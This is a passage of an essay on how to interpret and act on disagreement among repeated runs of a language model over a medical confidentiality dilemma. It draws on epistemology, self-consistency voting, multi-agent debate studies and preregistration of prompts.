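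Egan and Elga also discuss reasoners who are wrong more often than right. A user who learned that a model was wrong on 70% of questions of a certain type could reverse its verdicts. A reasoner who learned this about itself could not fix the problem that way, because the reversed verdict would be another product of the same bad judgment and would have to be reversed again. Egan and Elga conclude that suspending judgment is the only stable response.

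### Standing by an argument that still looks sound

The user might instead reread the two pages, find nothing wrong and keep her belief. Ronald Dworkin, whose view Vavova reports, defends something like this. He argues that if a person has good reasons for a belief, they are just as good after she learns how she came to have them, and she can consider herself lucky to have them.

Elga gives a stronger argument. He imagines parents who toss a coin to decide which twin gets a treatment that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive and which gets a treatment with the opposite effect. Years later they show the twins a video of the toss. Each twin will reconsider and end up with some opinion, and each should accept that the toss helped produce it. If nobody could reasonably hold an opinion while believing that, nobody reasonable could ever learn that such a toss had happened, which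 Elga finds absurd. So it must sometimes be reasonable to stand by a considered judgment while admitting to having been lucky.

Elga doesn't extend this argument to perception. If someone tossed a coin last night to decide whether to put your brain in a vat and feed it false experiences, you can't assume you were lucky, because you can step back from how things look and consider that it might be misleading. You can't do the same with a considered judgment, because you have no further standpoint from which to assess it. This distinction matters for AI because a user is outside the run and can treat its verdict like an instrument reading, without having to stand by it as her own. She can rely on Elga's argument only after she has weighed both sides herself.

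It can also be reasonable to reject an argument one can't answer. In Fantl's example, someone who can't find the hidden division by zero in a proof that 2 = 1 should still reject it, because her total evidence that 2 isn't 1 is much stronger. The same holds for clear cases in ethics. If three runs in twenty produced an ingenious defence of torturing a child for fun, a reader could dismiss it without finding the error. Ballantyne doubts that people's evidence is this strong in most controversies, while Fantl is more optimistic. Ballantyne's doubt seems right in the doctor's case, since few people could claim it is as obvious that secrecy is wrong as that 2 isn't 1.

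The main difficulty with standing by an argument is that its author can check faulty reasoning and miss the fault. A hypoxic pilot can recheck her sum and find no error because she is still short of oxygen. A run that reviews its own reasoning also has that reasoning in its context, and *The Cost of Reasoning* found that this made answers more probable but no more accurate.

White replies that demanding independent support for every judgment leads to general scepticism, because nobody can prove that their reasoning works without using it. Vavova accepts this but argues that people must still respond to independent evidence that they are unreliable, even if they don't need independent proof that they are reliable. Before the restarts, the user knew only that another run might disagree, but now she has a measured disagreement rate of 40%.

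### When the same evidence permits two verdicts

Perhaps neither group of runs made a mistake. Permissivism is the view that people can sometimes respond rationally to the same evidence in more than one way. Its appeal comes from cases such as a divided jury, where it seems harsh to call either side irrational. Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2023), in *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?*, count over 80 papers on the subject since White criticised permissivism in 2005.

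In that article, *Epistemic Permissivism*, White objects with the case of a juror whose evidence makes it rational to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. The juror could study the evidence for a week, or she could swallow a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. Either way, she would end up with a belief that the evidence permits. If studying the evidence gives her no better chance of reaching the truth than the pill does, it is hard to see why she should bother studying it or trust the belief that results.

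Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism. She argues that what it is rational to believe depends on a person's epistemic standards as well as her evidence. A scientist who gives more weight to simple theories and one who gives more weight to theories that explain more may reasonably accept different theories. A juror trusts her own standards to lead her towards the truth, so she expects to do better by applying them than by taking the pill. Schoenfield uses this to answer some worries about irrelevant influences. But Vavova notes that Schoenfield makes an exception for Cohen, who may have violated his own standards at Oxford.

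Schoenfield's reply works less well for a run of a language model because it assumes a reasoner whose standards were in place before the evidence arrived. If a random draw in the run's opening sentence set its standards, that draw played the same role as the pill. Even if the run then applied those standards consistently, a user has no reason to trust them more than the standards another draw would have produced.

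The runs' stated confidence is a further problem. Suppose the evidence in the doctor's case permits any credence from 40% to 60% that the doctor should disclose. Runs forced to choose could then reasonably split, since some would be just above 50% and others just below, but none could reasonably state 97% confidence. For the actual runs to be rational, the same evidence would have to permit near certainty in two opposite conclusions, which is a much more extreme permissivism than divided juries suggest.

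Permissivism also answers only part of the user's question, because two runs can both be reasonable and still give the doctor incompatible advice. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* objects that philosophical disputes are about which view is true, not only whether each side has reasoned correctly. It adds that permissivism becomes less plausible when a dispute has three or more rival views, as many do.

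### A proof that two runs in ten find

A simple mathematical case tests the advice to follow the verdict share. An experimenter asks ten runs whether $n^2+n+41$ is a prime number for every whole number $n$ from zero upwards. Eight runs try the first twenty or thirty values, get a prime each time and answer "yes". The other two notice what happens at $n=40$:

$$40^2+40+41 = 1681 = 41\times 41$$

So the answer is "no". Someone who set her credence to the share of runs that returned each answer would be 80% confident in "yes". Once she multiplies 41 by 41, that confidence should drop to almost zero, however many more runs return "yes". She also knows why the majority went wrong, because every value up to 39 gives a prime and those runs stopped checking too early.

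Multiplication helps in this example because people on both sides would accept it as a check before knowing whom it favours. The believer in a round earth whom Cohen discusses can escape Cohen's argument for the same reason. The example doesn't justify standing by one's own argument, since the eight runs could reread their lists of primes and find no error in any line.

The example also shows that restarts can turn up a counterexample that a single run would probably miss. If each run has a 20% chance of finding it, ten runs have an 89% chance of finding it at least once. Someone who only counts verdicts would ignore the counterexample, even though it is the most valuable result of the ten runs.

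### Checking a moral argument

People can check some parts of an argument about the doctor almost as firmly as they can check the multiplication. A run's argument for disclosure might be that the sister is at risk, that early treatment would help her, that preventing serious harm justifies breaking a promise, and that the doctor should therefore tell her. A geneticist can assess the risk and the treatment, a logician can confirm that the conclusion follows, and anyone can compare the run's summary with the original story. These checks don't test the claim that preventing serious harm justifies breaking a promise, which is probably where the two groups of runs disagree.

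For a moral principle, the closest equivalent to $n=40$ is a case where the principle gives an unacceptable result. Suppose a run that favors secrecy relies on the principle that a doctor may never break a promise of confidentiality. Nearly everyone would accept as a counterexample a patient who confides that he has poisoned the town's water supply. But the run's verdict can survive, because a weaker principle, such as keeping promises unless many lives are at stake, still supports secrecy in the sister's case. Such counterexamples eliminate arguments far more often than they eliminate verdicts. A determined defender can also accept the strange result and keep the principle, whereas nobody can deny that 41 × 41 is composite.

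Using another run as the checker raises the pilot's problem again. Suppose a model writes 100 arguments. Sixty are sound, twenty contain a slip specific to that run, and twenty contain a fault built into the weights, such as treating the narrator's account as neutral. A fresh run of the same model approves 90% of the sound arguments and catches 90% of the slips, but it also approves 90% of the arguments with the built-in fault because it shares that fault.

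| | Sound | Slip | Built-in fault | Share of approved arguments that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% |
| One check by the same model | 54 | 2 | 18 | 73% |
| Two checks by the same model | 48.6 | 0.2 | 16.2 | 75% |
| One check by a model that catches half of the built-in faults | 54 | 2 | 10 | 82% |

In this invented example, the share of arguments that are sound never rises above 75%, however many times the same model checks them. Such a ceiling appears whenever the checker approves built-in faults as readily as sound arguments. Mathematicians can avoid it by giving a proof to a program that tests every step mechanically and shares nothing with the model that wrote the proof, but ethics has no such program. A model from another company helps somewhat, though results from Kohli and from Hossain and colleagues suggest that it will have many of the same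 faults. A person whose moral education differed from the model's training data may be better at catching built-in faults.

Checking can be worthwhile even when the tally is too lopsided to change anyone's mind. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes "gray cases", in which learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief causes worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up, and argues that the worry can still give someone a practical reason to act. If seventeen runs had ended in "disclose" and three in "keep the secret", the user might reasonably keep her belief and still read the three dissenting runs.

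### Restarting a whole process of reflection

A single run gives one verdict on one case, but philosophers usually expect people reasoning about morality to compare their judgments about many cases with general principles and revise whichever fits worse. When the judgments and principles support each other and need no further revision, the person is in what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. In Elga's version of Cohen's story, where the standards differ, Oxford and Harvard students each reach a reflective equilibrium, and the two are incompatible.

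The doctor's case shows how this could happen. One person starts from judgments about priests, lawyers and journalists who keep secrets under pressure. She concludes that professionals must keep confidences, so the doctor should say nothing. Another starts from people who could prevent a disaster by speaking up. He concludes that one must warn others of serious danger, so the doctor should tell the sister. Each then considers the other's cases and makes small exceptions for them. Both could end up with consistent views and still disagree about what the doctor should do.

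In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel used computer simulations to test whether such processes converge. The simulated agents follow a formal model developed by Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun. Each agent starts with a set of sentences it accepts, chooses the theory that best balances simplicity against fit with those sentences, and then revises the sentences in light of the theory. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Agents that started from different sentences didn't all reach the same end point, but they agreed more at the end than at the beginning. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view, but not just any view.

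Some of the remaining disagreement arises because the model is designed to reward agents for staying close to the sentences they started with, and it is disputed whether a moral reasoner should value this. The simulations also use small sets of abstract sentences, so they show what this procedure can do but not how far human moral views would converge.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. His proposal uses the term "spread" for the unpredictability of the result. A person has a large spread on a question if their extrapolated wishes could come out in several ways. In his everyday example, someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on factors that are random or impossible to compute.

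Yudkowsky treated spread in a person's extrapolated wishes as a reason for the AI to hold back. The AI was to act where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly, each person's wishes had little spread, and few people strongly objected. Restarts of a single model resemble repeated extrapolations of one person, so on his scheme a twelve-to-eight split would count against acting, whether or not other people agreed. The proposal left open the hard question of how the extrapolation should work. Someone has to choose a method, and different methods could produce different wishes, with very little spread under each.

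In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith examines the view that a person ought to value whatever an idealised version of her would value. There are many ways to idealise someone. She could learn the facts in a different order, talk to different people, or live for a thousand years before deciding, and the resulting versions of her might reject one another's values. Carlsmith doubts that any fact makes one of these processes authoritative. He suggests that people may have to choose some of their values rather than work them out from what an idealised self would value.

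An experimenter who restarts an AI's reflection must also decide, on a smaller scale, which cases the model considers first, how long it reflects and when it stops. If every run starts with the same ten cases, the runs may agree because of those cases. Varying the cases and their order would be a stronger test than resampling the same prompt, because differences in that part of the process separated the two people in the example.

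### What realists and anti-realists can conclude

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. The simple explanation they can give for convergence is that careful reasoners are discovering the same facts. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), thought that people would largely agree if they knew the relevant facts and nothing distorted their thinking. He accepted that if people still disagreed deeply in those conditions, it would be hard to maintain that any of them could recognise moral truths.

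Other realists could accept lasting disagreement. A truth may be too difficult for anyone to reach, or reflection may preserve mistakes in a reasoner's starting point, as when a mathematician begins with a false axiom. But this defence weakens the case for trusting reflection. A realist who thinks that half of all perfectly coherent reasoners are wrong about the doctor needs some reason to believe that she is in the other half.

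Anti-realists can explain convergence without moral facts. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution shaped people's basic values by favoring those that helped their ancestors survive, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if these values also matched independent moral truths. Her argument works even if everyone agrees about morality. Convergence is easier to explain this way in language models, because a model's runs have a known common cause in its weights, and models from different companies learn from many of the same texts. One would therefore expect their conclusions to converge whether or not moral facts exist.

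Some anti-realists can accommodate a lack of convergence more easily than others. In *Ethics* (1977), J. L. Mackie took persistent moral disagreement as evidence against objective values, arguing that it is easier to explain by people's different ways of life than by their distorted views of such values. But Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), defined what people have reason to do by what they would all want if they were fully rational. On that definition, there is no single answer about what the doctor has reason to do if fully rational people wouldn't converge on the case.

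Someone who believes that moral truth depends on her own considered values could accept the twelve-to-eight split without worrying about objectivity. The count would be of limited interest to her, because it comes from the model's dispositions rather than her own reflection. She would learn more by reading one run from each side and seeing which considerations still move her after she has thought about both.

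## Acting on the spread: voting, discussion and deferral

Twelve runs ended in "disclose" and eight in "keep the secret", but someone still has to decide whether to tell the sister. The doctor could follow the majority, average the runs' credences, read the reasons on both sides, or hand the question to a colleague or an ethics committee.

### Taking the majority verdict

Voting over runs became a standard technique after the 2022 paper *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, in which Wang, Wei and colleagues had models reason through each problem 40 times and kept the most common answer. On a set of school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The researchers supposed that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do.

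Voting lowers accuracy on questions where the model leans towards a wrong answer, as a short proof in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) confirms. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. A vote over 64 runs was less likely to be right than a single run on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because a few questions gained a lot. Agreement between runs didn't show when voting would work, since on the questions where the runs agreed most, the majority was right 52.5% of the time for one model and 28.6% for the other.

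In the doctor's case, the vote returns "disclose" and discards the eight other runs along with their reasons. It also doesn't show how narrow the result is. If the true share of runs favouring disclosure is 60%, another twenty runs would produce a majority for secrecy 13% of the time and a tie 12% of the time.

### Averaging the credences

An average takes account of confidence, which a vote ignores. If twelve runs give disclosure 97% and eight give it 3%, the average is 59%. If every run had given 55% to its own verdict, the average would be 51%. But when all the runs are nearly certain, the average is close to the share of runs that favored disclosure, and a reader who sees only "59%" can't tell that the runs contradicted each other.

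The result also depends on how the judgments are combined. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 67%. Multiplying the odds together, which would suit independent witnesses, gives about a million to one for disclosure. Nobody can check which figure is best without knowing the correct answer. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools several models' moral judgments in two ways, by a simple mean and by a fitted statistical model. It compares the results with human judgments because there is no objective standard.

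Giving confident runs more weight in a vote seems to add little, even on questions with an answer key. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tried seven such methods with eight models on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

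### Reporting the split or asking a person

A report of the split could read: "Twelve of twenty runs favoured telling the sister, because she may be able to prevent serious illness. Eight favoured secrecy, because patients who can't rely on a promise may stop confiding in doctors." Dickerson and colleagues argue that a system should show moral uncertainty where people have it, and a report like this does so. But the doctor gets no clear recommendation and has to spend time weighing two cases. A report can also make a bad argument look respectable, so whoever prepares it should read the minority runs and mark any that misread the story.

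Asking a person brings in knowledge and values that the model may lack. It also takes time, and the secret is kept from the sister until the person answers, so deferring is temporarily the same as deciding for secrecy. People also waver on close cases, as the repeated kidney choices showed. A colleague should write down an opinion before seeing the tally of the runs, or the tally will partly shape that opinion.

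### Collecting the runs before they interact

The doctor might instead let the twenty runs discuss the case and settle on an answer. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared this approach with counting first answers. Five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered seven sets of questions. On average, a single copy was right 72.1% of the time, the best of nine debate formats 73.8%, and a vote without debate 76.9%. Nearly all of the vote's advantage over the best debate format came from the arithmetic questions. The two were level on the other six sets, so debate did not improve on voting.

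Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each copy treats the others' answers as evidence and updates its belief accordingly. A debate can raise or lower a copy's belief in the right answer, but the average change over many debates is zero. The copies in the model count answers and don't judge arguments, so the result doesn't rule out that a good objection can help. The model does show how discussion can create agreement without adding knowledge. If every discussion of the doctor's case ended in unanimity and average support for disclosure stayed at 60%, all twenty copies would choose "disclose" in 60% of discussions and "keep the secret" in the other 40%, and either result would look far stronger than a twelve-to-eight split.

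Discussion can also move the average on moral questions. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had copies of the same model discuss dilemmas in pairs or threes for six rounds. After discussion, all six models rated directly harming one person to save several as more acceptable than they did alone, though for GPT-4.1 the increase was statistically significant only in groups of three. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great after discussion. The groups also wrote much more than the solo models and were told to work towards a shared judgment, so discussion itself may not be the only cause.

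### How debate changed moral verdicts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied debate between different models. They used the 1,000 posts that most divided commenters, out of 3,272 collected from the Reddit forum they also used in their work on fragility. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each gave one of five verdicts and explained it. In the simultaneous version, two models answered without seeing each other's verdict. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and replied again, for up to four rounds.

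| Pair | Agreed before any debate | Still disagreed after four rounds | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Gemini and GPT-4.1 | 53.6% | 17.4% | Gemini 41.2%, GPT-4.1 0.6% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

The last row is slightly doubtful, because the published shares for that pair add up to 103%. The rates of change also cover all 1,000 posts, including those on which the models agreed at once. On the disputed posts alone, Claude changed its verdict in 83% of its debates with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 9% of those debates and in about 1% of its debates with Gemini. When these debates ended in agreement, it was therefore mostly because the other model had changed its verdict. GPT-4.1 also cleared the narrator in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, compared with 51%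 to 56% for the other two models, so a panel that includes it would tend to clear narrators regardless of how good its arguments were.

In the sequential version, the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. Nearly 90% of debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in agreement within one round when Claude went first, but only 40% did when GPT-4.1 went first. On the same posts, the two models agreed in the first round 66% of the time when neither had seen the other's answer.

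GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict when both models answered at once, but it was the most likely of the three models to adopt another's verdict when it answered later. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that seeing one other model choose a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 9.2, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or practically no effect, for Claude. When all three models took turns, almost every debate ended in consensus.

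The models' reasons converged too. In simultaneous debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the values the two models cited rose by 30% to 60%. A reader who saw only the closing statements might think the models had independently reached the same verdict for similar reasons.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so some changes of verdict may be noise, but noise can't easily explain why one model gave way in 83% of disputes and the other in 9%. Newer models that reason at length have since replaced all three models in the study. An experimenter who wants independent verdicts should save them all before showing any run another run's output. A discussion can follow, and may be useful if one run has found a decisive objection, as with the value of 40 in the prime-number example. The report should then give the tallies from before and after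 the discussion.

### Stopping at a favourable moment

People can also create false agreement by choosing when to stop. Suppose each run of a model on the doctor's case is equally likely to end in either verdict. The doctor hopes for "disclose" and keeps running the model until "disclose" leads by three, or stops after twenty runs.

Such a lead appears in 50% of attempts. The doctor then reports 3–0, 4–1, 5–2 or a similar tally, with an average share of 76% for disclosure. If the doctor had always completed twenty runs, "disclose" would have finished three or more ahead in only 25% of attempts. With a limit of a hundred runs, the doctor would get the desired lead in about 75% of attempts, and with no limit, the doctor would always get it.

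Choosing among wordings has the same effect. If the doctor tries ten wordings with five runs each on this undecided model, there is a 27% chance that at least one wording returns "disclose" all five times. *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch, 2025) compares adjusting prompts until they give the desired output with p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. People can do this without bad intentions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) distinguishes the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable set-up leads to a false conclusion from the possibility of finding at least one that does.

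The remedy is to write down a plan before the first run. For the doctor's case, it might be:

- A colleague who doesn't know which verdict the doctor prefers writes ten wordings, and the model answers each one twice.
- The doctor completes all twenty runs, whatever the early results, and reports every one, including refusals and answers that fit no category.
- The plan states in advance what result would be enough to act on.
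- If the doctor adds runs or wordings later, the report lists them separately and gives the reason.

A written plan is weak protection if its author has already tried the runs in private. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released model, look at the result and revise the analysis immediately. Researchers can prevent this by committing to a test on a model that doesn't exist yet. The doctor can't wait for a new model, but could have a colleague do the runs.

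Some stopping rules remain valid however often someone looks at the tally. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, build one from an imaginary bet. In its simplest form, for two verdicts, the experimenter names "disclose" beforehand and starts with a stake of 1. Every run for "disclose" multiplies the stake by 1.2, and every run for secrecy multiplies it by 0.8. If "disclose" isn't really the more common verdict, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. At twelve to eight, the stake is

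$$1.2^{12}\times 0.8^{8}\approx 1.5$$

which is nowhere near 20. If the runs kept splitting 60/40, it would take about 150 of them to get there. Success would show only that "disclose" is the model's more common verdict, which Ota and colleagues carefully distinguish from its being correct.

The result also applies only to the prompt that produced the runs. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) applied a similar rule to Claude Haiku 4.5 on competition mathematics. Applied to each problem separately, the rule certified a majority answer on 24% of them, even though the model gave its leading answer in less than half of its runs on average across all the problems. This is another reason for the doctor to spread the runs over several wordings.

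### Setting the bar by stakes and reversibility

How much agreement is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. The doctor can't take back a disclosure, but can usually break a silence later. Suppose that wrongly telling the sister costs 100 units and wrongly keeping silent costs 40. Asking an ethics committee costs 5 in time and effort, and the committee is wrong 20% of the time. If the doctor's credence in disclosure is 60%, the expected costs are:

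| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose now | 0.4 × 100 | 40 |
| Keep the secret | 0.6 × 40 | 24 |
| Ask the committee | 5 + 0.2 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40) | 17.8 |

The committee is the best choice here, and following the majority verdict is the worst. Without a committee, the doctor should keep silent for now, even though the doctor thinks disclosure is more likely to be right.

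The doctor can't take the 60% credence from the verdict share, but doesn't need an exact figure. With these harm scores, asking the committee is best for any credence between 48% and 85%. If the sister needed treatment within days, wrongly keeping silent might also score 100 and the delay 30. Asking the committee would then never be the best choice, and the doctor should act at once on whichever verdict seems more likely. People who object to putting a broken promise and an illness on one scale can still use the structure by asking which mistake they could undo and how long they can safely wait.

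### Cost, delay, reassurance and paralysis

Twenty runs cost about twenty times as much as one, which is hard to justify for everyday questions. Five runs will usually reveal a split as even as 60/40. Someone who wants only the majority verdict can also stop once the remaining runs can't change it. In *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), a stopping rule that guarantees the same winner as sixteen runs saved 28.4% of them. However, stopping early leaves the full tally unknown. If the first eleven of twenty planned runs agree, the winner is certain, but the final count could be anything from 11–9 to 20–0. Delay is less of a problem because the runs are independent and can happen at the same time.

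A more serious objection is that unanimity reassures people more than it should. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet seldom varied their verdicts on identical prompts, even for everyday disputes, so a unanimous tally from such a model is normal and not particular evidence that the case is clear. The report can reduce this risk by stating how many wordings and models the runs covered, and whether the verdict stayed the same when the sister told the story. If the doctor tested only one wording on one model, it would be more honest to write "the model repeats itself" than "twenty out of twenty agree".

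The opposite worry is that people will refer every contested question to a committee and decide nothing. A rule based on stakes prevents this. If both mistakes in the doctor's example were a tenth as bad and the loss from asking the committee were still 5, choosing the better of the two verdicts would never have an expected loss above 2.9, so asking would never be worthwhile. When the stakes justify asking, the referral can have a deadline and a default. The doctor could give the committee a week, decide in advance what to do if no answer comes, and meanwhile urge the patient to tell her sister herself.
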